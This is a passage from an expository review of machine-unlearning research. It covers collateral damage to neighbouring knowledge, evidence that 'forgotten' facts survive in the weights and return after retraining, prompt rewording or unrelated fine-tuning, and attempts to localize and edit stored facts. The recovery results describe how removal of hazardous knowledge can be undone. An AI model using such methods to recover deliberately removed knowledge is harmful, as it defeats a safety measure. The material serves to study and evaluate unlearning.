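A single score on general knowledge can hide a large loss in one area, just as the average over all photographs hid the loss of couches. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) therefore measured damage at many distances from the target. They began with 1,273 questions about hazardous biology and had a language model name the topic of each, which gave 584 distinct topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and generated five multiple-choice questions from each article. Many articles appeared under several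 topics, which left 352,961 distinct questions.

The ten articles nearest to influenza B include influenza A. Rhinoviruses rank between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity between 250th and 500th. Unrelated subjects, such as the database program Berkeley DB, rank lower still. The ranking has some oddities. For example, the article closest to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of the same name. Human judges mostly agreed with the ranking at a coarse scale, picking the nearer topic 85% to 97% of the time when one was among the ten nearest and the other was far away.

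Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most on topics near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered on more distant topics, though the shape of the recovery varied. The recovery was smooth with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject. Gradient difference, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, caused a steep drop that persisted even on distant topics.

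Some of this distant damage may be closer to the unlearned material than it looks. The models had unlearned hazardous biology as a whole, and a question can be far from one seed topic but close to another. Rinberg and colleagues counted such a question at both distances, and each question appears at nearly eight distances on average. Damage close to one topic therefore raises the measured damage far from others. Counting each question only at its smallest distance would avoid this.

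The multiple-choice format could hide some damage too. The right answer is C for 44% of the questions, so a model that had lost all the tested knowledge and always chose C would still score 44%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, used smaller forget sets. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets, ten per topic, with 50 passages each. They then made two language models unlearn each set by three methods. They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The table gives results for gradient ascent without a retain term on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including the model's accuracy on questions about the passages.

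| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning ÷ before | Questions right before (%) | Questions right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same topic, not in the forget set | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

The damage decreases with distance from the unlearned material but extends to other topics. Scores on questions about other topics fell by 2.9 points, nearly as much as the 3.6 points on questions about the same topic. Part of the loss may therefore come from a general decline in the model, which would affect all text, rather than from interference with particular neighbours.

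The other two methods in the study, NPO and UNDIAL, did far less damage, but they also caused far less forgetting. They raised perplexity on the forget set by 5% to 65% on average, whereas gradient ascent multiplied it by about 5 in Llama and 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. A method can always reduce collateral damage by causing less forgetting, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of forgetting constant.

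### Predicting and reducing the damage

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. For each forget set and each set of other passages, they wanted to predict

$\rho = \dfrac{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the other passages})}{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the forget set})}$

A value of 0 means that unlearning did not affect the other passages, and 1 means that it affected them as much as the forget set. The perplexity ratios in the table correspond to about 0.78 for passages on the same topic and 0.52 for those on other topics.

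Their predictions used 80 features of the texts, such as passage length, vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings (vectors that represent a passage's meaning). This distance was the strongest single predictor, with larger distances predicting less damage. On a topic left out of the fitting, the best of three statistical models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. The upper end is somewhat inflated because they used the test results to choose the best statistical model for each case.

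The evidence on ranking is less consistent. For UNDIAL, Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and observed damage across both language models, but a control experiment with the same evaluation procedure gives only 0.59 for Llama. There, the distance and similarity of the average embeddings did as well as the full set of features for UNDIAL, but clearly worse for the other two methods. Similarity between texts is therefore a useful warning sign, but its reliability is uncertain.

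Xu and colleagues also found that retained items lost more when their internal representations were closer to those of the forget set. To protect these items, they sampled the closest ones more often during unlearning. In two versions of their training procedure, this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 and from 65.3 to 71.1, while the score on forgotten facts changed by half a point or less. Some of the damage near the forget set could therefore be avoided without forgetting less. Interleaving similarly prevents interference between items even though they still share weights.

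### Models with biology set apart

The findings on distance suggest that unlearning does more damage when the two kinds of knowledge are more entangled in the model. But this evidence is weak, because texts that are close in meaning differ from distant texts in many other ways. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested the idea by changing the model while keeping the texts and unlearning methods the same.

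Six language models, each with 254 million parameters and 16 layers, were trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text and were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science formed an "adjacent" set, and everything else was the retain set.

They used selective gradient masking (Shilov et al., 2025) to separate biology from the rest. It is a form of gradient routing, a training method that determines which weights each example may change. Selective gradient masking reserves a small group of weights for biology in every layer, here one attention head out of 32 and 64 feed-forward units out of 4,096. Training then treats three groups of text differently.

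| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | All | Only the biology weights |
| A random 10% of the other articles | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| The remaining 90% | All | All |

The treatment of biology articles concentrates what the model learns from them in the reserved weights. The treatment of the random 10% trains the model to handle other subjects without those weights. Shilov and colleagues designed the method so that a developer could remove the biology knowledge after training by deleting the reserved weights. Wybitul and colleagues left these weights in place and gave the unlearning methods no information about them.

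The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. Scattering the masked steps throughout training would have made it hard to vary the degree of separation gradually, because even a little scattered masking produces substantial separation. When some examples of a subject train a reserved group of weights, that group also tends to take up related knowledge from unlabelled examples, an effect researchers call absorption.

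To check the separation, Wybitul and colleagues took 1,024 passages from each set and averaged the model's final-layer activity over each passage. By three measures, the averages for biology text and retained text moved further apart as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Retained and adjacent text also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

Wybitul and colleagues then made each model unlearn biology using weighted gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence regularization. The last method trains on retained text while rewarding distance from the original weights, so knowledge that the retained text doesn't use tends to decay. They tried four to six settings of each method with five random seeds, and stopped a run soon after its error on biology exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles.

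They compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the error on biology text kept out of training, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The table gives the rise in error on other text for the least separated model, divided by the same rise for the most separated ones.

| Unlearning method | Cost ratio on retained text | Result on adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 | About 4 |
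| RMU | About 4 | No clear order |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 | Same order, with overlapping error bars |

Unlearning therefore did less collateral damage in the more separated models under all three methods, and the result for weighted gradient ascent is clear. For weight divergence, the error bars overlapped on retained text as well. Under RMU, the model with only 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models, which doesn't fit the trend. RMU's fourfold difference on retained text is also between two very small amounts of damage.

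### What else the masking may have changed

This test is stronger than earlier ones because every model learned from the same articles and underwent the same unlearning methods. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking changes more than separation. It also concentrates biology knowledge in a small group of weights, so the benefit might come from where the knowledge is stored rather than from how little it overlaps with other knowledge. Experiments on localization examine that possibility directly.

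Masking may also weaken a model's knowledge of biology, because biology articles can change so few of its weights. The models started with different errors, and Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's losses from its own starting point. An increase of 0.4 might be easier to produce in a model that had learned biology less firmly.

They measured separation in the model's activity, which is only indirect evidence about its weights. With masking, biology still shares weights with other subjects, because the model uses all its weights when it reads a biology article. But masking trains the model to depend less on the biology weights for other subjects. Unlearning can then alter those weights with less effect on the other subjects, even though many other weights are still shared. Measuring how much the gradients overlap before unlearning would test this explanation.

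The study also used only one model for each level of masking, and its five random seeds varied only the unlearning. Under weighted gradient ascent the models fell into two groups, those with up to 40% masking and those with at least 60%, so the evidence for a gradual relationship is limited. Training several models at each level would show how much they differ by chance.

### Does the damage depend on the method or the model?

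Rinberg and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They found nearly identical damage curves across several language models and concluded that the curve depends mainly on the unlearning method. Their evidence is limited, because they ran ELM on four models, RMU on only two, and the other six methods on one. Two of the four models are also closely related, since Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B.

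The two results are compatible even if the curves are as similar as Rinberg and colleagues report. How much unlearning disturbs a retained item depends on how the method changes the weights and how much the item relies on the weights that change. Rinberg and colleagues tested widely varying methods, but only on models that developers had trained in ordinary ways on large amounts of general text. Such models may have similar patterns of overlap, in which case most of the visible differences would come from the method. Wybitul and colleagues deliberately created a structural difference that ordinary training might never produce.

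In their experiment, the collateral damage to retained text was about a hundred times smaller under RMU than under weight divergence, whereas separating biology reduced the damage by a factor of four at most. For someone who already has a trained model, choosing a better method is therefore likely to help more than knowledge of the model's structure. A developer who expects to remove a subject later can both separate that subject and choose a better method, though the evidence that separation helps comes from models far smaller than those in commercial use.

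## What remains of an item that seems forgotten

When a network gives a wrong answer, the item's trace may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but inaccessible, as the savings in the addition network suggested. Neuroscientists face the same question about animals. *Engram neurons*, a review of their work, describes memories that seemed lost since infancy but had only become inaccessible. They returned when experimenters stimulated the hippocampal cells involved in storing them.

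In the two-weight memory, a trace of item 1 remains even after its output becomes wrong. Item 1 had target 1, and training on item 2 reduced item 1's output to 0.04. If item 1's target had been −1, the same two stages of training would have ended with an output of −1.24. Both outputs are wrong, but the final weights still depend on item 1's target: they are (0.04, −1.28) in the first case and (−1.24, −0.32) in the second. If the two items had the same input, training on item 2 would lead to the same weights in both cases and leave no trace of item 1's target.

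Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in this way. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer only if

$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the fact had been different, the final weights would not be predictably different. Checking this directly would require training many models on different versions of the fact. Researchers usually retrain a model on other facts instead, and see whether the missing one comes back.

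### Relearning part of a set

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found that retraining a network on some old items can also recover others. Their network had 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units, and learned 100 associations between random strings of ten binary digits in 1,300 passes through the set. They then trained it on five new associations for 400 passes without rehearsing the old ones, which worsened its answers to the old ones. They then retrained it on 50 of the original 100 and measured its error on the other 50.

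In the early passes, the error on the unpractised associations fell almost as fast as the error on the practised ones. The same happened when Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on only 10 associations and tested the other 90. The pairings were random, so the network could not have worked out the others from the practised ones, and the information about them must have survived in the weights.

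Each connection in this network had two weights, and the network used their sum. The slow weight changed gradually and held long-term knowledge. The fast weight changed more at each step but shrank by 1% after every update, so it mostly reflected recent practice. During retraining, the fast weights roughly cancelled the changes the five new associations had made to the slow weights. When the fast weights faded, the new associations came back. The network could therefore recover the old set for a while without permanently losing the new one. Recovering the old set doesn't require fast weights, since Hinton and Plaut's analysis also applies to a network with one weight per connection.

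In a network without hidden units, practising one item should also improve another at the start of retraining. The expected benefit, as a fraction of the benefit from practising the other item directly, is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. This is about 0.25 for random strings of half 1s and half 0s. If practising an item directly improves it by 1 unit, practising 50 items improves each of them by 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units and an unpractised item by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units, or 94% as much. With 10 practised items, the figure is 77%. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues.

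### The mathematics of free-lunch learning

Stone and Jupp (2007) proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that when a linear memory completely relearns part of the old set, the remaining items also improve on average. They called this free-lunch learning because those items get no practice.

Suppose the weights $w_0$ give the right answer for every old item, and new learning moves them to $w_0 + v$. The output for an old item with input $x$ is then wrong by $x \cdot v$. Relearning some of the old items by gradient descent moves the weights only in the directions spanned by those items' inputs, and it stops at the nearest point where all of those items are right. This removes $p$, the part of $v$ in those directions, and leaves the rest, $q$. The error on an old item that the network has not relearned therefore changes from $x \cdot (p+q)$ to $x \cdot q$.

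Now let the memory have $n$ weights and relearn $n_2$ items, and let $v$ point in a random direction. The relearned inputs span $n_2$ of the $n$ dimensions, so on average $p$ accounts for a share $n_2/n$ of the squared length of $v$. If $x$ is also random, its expected squared error is $\|x\|^2\|v\|^2/n$ before relearning, and relearning removes the share $n_2/n$ of it:

$\text{expected fall in squared error} = \dfrac{n_2}{n^2}\,\|x\|^2\,\|v\|^2$

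For example, a memory with 100 weights might learn 100 items, have its weights displaced by a distance of 1, and then relearn 30 of the items. Each input has 100 random components with variance 1, so its squared length is about 100. Before relearning, the expected squared error on each of the other 70 items is 100 × 1/100 = 1. Relearning removes 30% of the squared displacement, so this error falls to 0.7. Stone and Jupp's theorem gives the same improvement, 30/100² × 100 × 1 = 0.30. In their simulations, relearning half the items removed about half the error on the rest, as the theorem predicts.

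Another of their theorems gives a lower limit on how often the effect occurs. In this example, the total error on the other 70 items falls with a probability of at least 86%. Under the same assumptions, the error on any one of them falls with a probability of only about 60%, so many items can get worse even when the total error falls. This happens because relearning sometimes removes a part of the displacement that was cancelling another part.

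In superposed storage, one change to the weights can damage every item, so partly reversing that change can often help every item recover. In a lookup table, by contrast, restoring 30 of 100 damaged rows would do nothing for the other 70.

### When relearning does not help

Relearning one item has no effect on another if their inputs are perpendicular. The other items also recover only slightly when the network has many more weights than relearned items. With 1,000 weights instead of 100, relearning 30 items removes only 3% of the expected error on the others.

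This result changes when all the inputs have a direction in common. When the input units are on or off at random, as in Hinton and Plaut's experiment, half of each input's squared length lies along the average input. Relearning ten items corrects most of the displacement in that direction, which removes about 45% of the expected squared error on every other item, however many weights there are.

The derivation also assumes that the displacement is random. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, studied weights that instead shrink towards zero, and found that relearning some items then worsens the others on average. The correct weights in the two-weight memory are (1, −2). Halving them gives (0.5, −1), which produces 0.5 for item 1 and −0.5 for item 2. Relearning item 2 moves the weights to (0.2, −1.4), so item 1's output falls from 0.5 to 0.2, further from its target.

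Relearning some items after the weights have shrunk can raise the error on the others, because the correction depends only on the inputs and targets of the relearned items. If the other items' targets are unrelated to these, the correction adds a random amount to their outputs. Some of these outputs improve by chance, but the average squared error rises. For a memory with 100 weights and 100 items, halving the weights and relearning half the items roughly doubles the error on the rest.

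In 2007, Stone and Jupp called free-lunch learning a necessary consequence of distributed storage. Their later result contradicts this, because the storage is the same in both cases and only the cause of the forgetting differs. The evidence from people is also mixed. In one experiment, people who had partly forgotten a scrambled keyboard relearned some of the letter positions and got better at the others, but not every similar study has found this effect.

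### Unlearned facts that return

Deeb and Roger ran a test of unlearning that resembles Hinton and Plaut's experiment. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that are of little help in guessing one another, such as the years of different events in the twentieth century. For the unlearning, they used RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, at settings that lowered the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%.

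The researchers measured what remained by dividing the model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the ratio was at least 88% with every method. This somewhat overstates how much survived, because a model with no knowledge would still get about a quarter of the four-choice questions right. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which is about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing.

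They also used invented birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. The table gives the results after retraining on other birthdays.

| Model's history with the birthdays | Result on birthdays not used in retraining |
|---|---|
| Learned, then unlearned with RMU | High ratio to the original model's accuracy |
| Learned, then unlearned with gradient ascent or wrong answers | Ratio under 35% |
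| Never learned | 31.2% correct at best |
| Learned in the first half of the layers, then unlearned by changing only the second half | Accuracy rose from 35% to 83% |

A ratio under 35% means the model got fewer than 35% of the questions right, close to the result for the model that never learned the birthdays. The test therefore found little or no trace of these facts after two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse, so tests on freshly taught facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

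In the last case in the table, the researchers knew that the trace had survived because unlearning had not changed the layers that learned the birthdays. Recovering the birthdays therefore shows that the test can detect hidden knowledge. Failing to recover a fact is weaker evidence that it is gone, since each fact could be hidden in a different way, and retraining on some would then not reveal the others.

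### Spurious forgetting

Ordinary training on new material can also hide old facts without removing them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

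At various points in this training, they took a copy of the model, retrained it on the questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Copies taken at step 150 answered nearly 100% of the test questions correctly, and copies taken at the end of the training on new people answered 96% correctly. The attributes were random, so the model could not have worked out one person's birthday or employer from another's, and nearly all the facts must have survived.

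Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task. The weight changes support their account, because the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, and so may have largely undone its effect. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) places the disruption in the first few tokens of an answer, where a wrong start can make the model fail even if it still has the fact.

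### Does retraining only teach the model how to answer?

Retraining might raise a model's scores without showing much about stored facts, by teaching it the test format, making it more willing to answer, or improving its guesses about facts it doesn't have. For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger's results largely rule out better guessing, since the same multiple-choice practice raised a model that had never learned them to only 31.2%. Deeb and Roger also gave the original model the same retraining, so any benefit from learning the format affected both sides of the comparison. For knowledge from original training, they had no model that had never learned the facts, so educated guesses may explain some of the recovery.

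Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that training on unrelated data could restore nearly all of a model's performance from before unlearning. Rewording the questions or adding a few examples to the prompt could also raise its accuracy on the unlearned material more than tenfold. Neither change to the prompt alters any weights, so those answers were probably still in the model, and retraining on related facts was not necessary to recover them.

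Small networks can also benefit from unrelated training. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) trained a network like Hinton and Plaut's on 100 associations and then on five new ones, which damaged the first set. They then trained it on another five, and repeated the last two stages with different sets for 380 runs in total. In 63% of the runs, the first pass through the last set improved performance on the original 100. By the end of the fifth pass, fewer than half of the runs were still better than before that training. When random noise had caused the damage instead, most runs remained better for all 50 passes. An experiment on recovery therefore needs a control in which the network trains on new items. Stone and Jupp proved that, in a linear memory, training on new items helps the old items no more, on average, than relearning some of the old ones.

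Free-lunch learning from a random displacement can't explain Deeb and Roger's results either. The model has more than ten million weights for each of the 628 retrained facts, so relearning those facts should have removed a negligible share of the error on the others, even if each fact constrains the outputs for several tokens. The displacement must have been concentrated in directions that the facts share. A general readiness to answer would also involve a change in shared directions, so the sceptic's explanation and the geometric one may describe the same thing. On either view, the retraining restored access to facts already in the weights.

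### A shift that training reverses by itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which recall of old facts partly recovers without any retraining on them. They trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's attributes came from a separate half of the possible answers, so that, for example, the two groups had different sets of home cities. They then trained the model only on new people whose attributes came from B's half. Recall of the facts about A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new people's attributes came from both halves, recall of the facts about A declined slowly, without the initial collapse.

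To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a simpler memory in which each fact has the key

$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$

Here $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to one fact, and both have length 1, so the overlap of two keys is about $\alpha$. At first, every new fact requires a similar correction towards the half of the answers that B uses. These corrections add up and move the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, so the model is more likely to give B's answers even when the question is about someone in A. Corrections specific to one new fact affect the old facts only through small chance overlaps, and these effects mostly cancel.

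The shift later reverses because transformers normalize their activity, rescaling each vector to a fixed length. If the part specific to a fact has length 1 and the common shift grows to 3, normalization reduces the specific part to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of the length it would have without the shift. Shrinking the specific parts initially reduces the error on the new facts, because those parts still favour wrong answers. Once they favour the right answers, shrinking them increases the error, so gradient descent reduces the shift and the answers for A return.

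Palit and colleagues checked this explanation in the transformer by subtracting the average change in output scores for facts about A. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to individual facts. Those changes accumulated and did not reverse. Items can therefore recover together only from the damage they share.

The results were similar in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, when the new facts were arbitrary attributes of invented people. When the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, the old facts did not recover during training. Most of them were still in the weights, however, because they returned when the strongest single direction was removed from each weight matrix's update. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The common shift may have remained useful for the real products,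 since a car's name suggests that its manufacturer is a carmaker. This explanation is less certain, because the two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model.

### How far the weights have moved

If unlearning often leaves facts in place, one possible remedy is to move the weights further from where they were. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), cited in the unlearning survey *SoK* (2026), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues try to make unlearning resistant to tampering by regularizing the weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly blends the trained weights with random ones. After enough repetitions, the weights resemble those of an untrained network. This should slow relearning, but it would also remove everything the network was supposed to keep.

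The distance the weights have moved is not a reliable measure of how much has been forgotten. In a linear memory with a random displacement, relearning removes the same share of the error whatever the size of the displacement, though a larger displacement leaves more error behind. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) points out that modern networks can still predict well while large parts of them change. In the two-weight memory, an extreme example, changing the second weight by 100 leaves item 1's output unchanged.

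## How separable stored items are in trained networks

The relearning experiments show that a model can stop giving an answer while keeping most of what it needs to produce that answer. Whether stored items are separable is similarly ambiguous, because "separable" can mean at least four things.

### Four senses of "separable"

| Sense | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Location | The item has weights of its own, on which no other item's answer depends |
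| Intervention | Someone can change the item's answer and leave the other answers as they were |
| Read-out | Someone can recover the item's content without getting other items mixed in |
| Causal role | There is a fact about whether the item was active when the network gave a particular answer |

One stored item can be changed without disturbing another even when both depend on the same weights. In the memory that gives 1 for the input (1, 1) and −1 for (1, −1), both answers depend on both weights. But raising both weights by the same amount changes only the answer for (1, 1), and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount changes only the answer for (1, −1).

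Being able to read a stored item doesn't guarantee that it can be changed on its own either. A linear unit with weights (1, −2) outputs 1 for the input (1, 0), −1 for (0.6, 0.8) and −2 for (0, 1). If all three are stored items, presenting each input gives its exact answer. But whatever the weights, the answer for (0.6, 0.8) equals 0.6 times the answer for (1, 0) plus 0.8 times the answer for (0, 1), so changing it also changes at least one of the others.

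Causal role is the hardest to pin down. Suppose the same memory stores only the items (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which can each be read and changed alone, and (0, 1) is a new input. The memory outputs −2. Did the item (1, 0) play any part in that? There are at least two reasonable ways to divide the weights between the items:

$(1,\ -2) = (2.5,\ 0) + (-1.5,\ -2)$

$(1,\ -2) = (1,\ -0.75) + (0,\ -1.25)$

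In the upper line, each part is a multiple of one item's input, which is how gradient descent builds up the weights from zero, and the item (1, 0) contributes nothing to the new answer. In the lower line, each part produces one item's answer and gives 0 for the other item's input, and the item (1, 0) contributes −0.75 of the −2. Both divisions add up to the same weights, so the weights alone don't determine whether the item was active.

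### Where a fact seems to be and where editing works

Meng and colleagues chose the layer that ROME edits by using causal tracing, which finds the layers whose activity restores a disrupted fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and facts are best edited where they are stored, then edits should work best at the layers tracing identifies.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the feed-forward layers, then edited it at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

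Many facts traced to layers well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but this did not affect how well the edits worked. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

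ROME worked so well almost everywhere that tracing had little variation in editing success left to explain. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly linked to editing success when they added noise to the subject's name and trained the model to give the right answer anyway, a task that closely resembles tracing.

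Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact could be stored in many layers and happens to be stored in some of them. Information accumulates from layer to layer, so a strong edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. On this view, tracing measures where activity carries the fact on the way to an answer, not where a weight change would be effective. The result means that a successful edit at some layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there, but it doesn't show that facts have no location.

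An edited model can also give the new answer while still storing the old one, and the choice of which part to edit may matter more for this problem. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed which sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes, using the same fine-tuning procedure on different parts of the model. They chose one set of parts by causal tracing. Another set was the "fact lookup" layers, where the model adds information about the athlete's sport to its representation of the name. They found these layers by training probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the sport from the model's activations, and identifying where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

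The differences appeared when the tests departed from the training wording. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After edits guided by tracing, probes could also still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly.

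Guo and colleagues argue that tracing tends to select parts that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, so changing those parts leaves the fact available through other routes. The relearning evidence comes from a single task, though. When the edits covered everyone who played a given sport, relearning was too easy to be informative, and on CounterFact the models relearned almost nothing regardless of where the edit was made.

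### Facts planted in known weights

With all of these methods, researchers have to infer where a fact is stored. Two groups avoided this by training facts into weights they had chosen beforehand, but they reached different conclusions about whether knowing the location helps.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on questions about 90% of a set of fictitious authors. They then taught each model about the remaining 10% while changing only a random tenth of its value vectors, the outgoing weights of hidden units in the feed-forward layers. Finally, they made each model unlearn that last group by changing either the same value vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

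Unlearning in the correct location gave no detectable advantage over unlearning in the wrong one. Lee and colleagues scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention on a scale from 0 to 1. With an unlearning method called NPO, the Llama model scored 0.619 when the right weights were used and 0.625 when the wrong ones were. Across four methods and both models, no difference came near statistical significance, and the average gaps were all below 0.02. In a further test, they trained the wrong weights to reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had never learned the forgotten facts, and this worked about as well as training the right ones.

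A network's original outputs can be restored without reversing the weight change that altered them. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 1, and training raises only $a$, to 3. Lowering $b$ to 1/3 restores every original output, although $a$ is still 3. A large network has many such ways to offset a change in one weight by changing others.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts at a finer scale, in individual weights scattered through models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. During further training, text about a group changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text changed all of them. They then used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

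They tested whether unlearning had changed the right weights by comparing weights inside the forget groups' share with weights outside it. The score is the probability that a random weight from inside shows more sign of the change than a random one from outside, so 0.5 is chance. When the smaller model unlearned email addresses, SimNPO scored highest of three existing methods, at 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was confined to the correct weights and scored 0.915.

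The results of the two experiments agree up to this point, since unlearning that missed the planted weights still changed the answers. Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the addresses. They retrained the models on other memorized personal data, prompted them 200 times for each forgotten person, and counted the people whose address appeared at least once. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, despite changing mostly the wrong weights.

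The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Lee and colleagues tested the models' outputs after unlearning but did not try to recover the facts. Guo and colleagues and the LACUNA experiments did, and both found some benefit from choosing the right weights. But the oracle used a different training objective from the methods it beat. A fairer comparison would apply one objective to the right weights and to an equal number of wrong ones, as Lee and colleagues did, and then attempt relearning.

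The weights that store an item are also not necessarily the best ones to change. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025) report that fine-tuning only the weights their procedure identifies as critical for the given examples yields better trade-offs than earlier methods. Lee and colleagues found that three existing ways of choosing weights did worse than choosing at random, so a good selection procedure is evidently hard to find.

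Neither planting experiment created items that are strictly separable by location. In LACUNA, information about the roughly 200 people in each group was stored in the same weights, and the model still used those weights to process every other kind of text. The experimenters controlled which weights training changed, but not which weights the model's answers depended on afterwards.

### Pieces of the weights that few inputs need

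Directions in weight space may be better units than individual weights for separating stored items. The items (1, 1) and (1, −1) share both weights but use perpendicular directions. Parameter decomposition looks for such directions in a trained network without a list of the items.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which expresses a network's weights as a sum of components, each of which can involve any of the weights. For each input, the method estimates how much each component contributed to the output, then runs the network with only the top few. Training adjusts the components so that these few reproduce the original output, and a penalty keeps each component simple. The method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed a version that needs less computation in *Stochastic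 Parameter Decomposition* (2025), and it recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a complete, though small, language model. Their method divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and a remainder:

$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + R$

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network predicts, for each piece and each token, an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1, so it can shrink or delete unimportant pieces but must leave fully important ones unchanged. Training rewards low importance values and penalizes any difference between the outputs of the reduced model and the original. The program chooses some of these reductions at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination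 that changes the outputs most.

Testing many combinations matters because pieces can cancel. The memory for (1, 1) and (1, −1) has weights (0, 1), which are the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 0), these pieces contribute 0.5 and −0.5. Deleting both leaves the output at 0, which suggests that neither was active, but deleting either one alone changes the output, so the method counts both as important. This is a definite test of causal role, but its result depends on how the method divided the weights.

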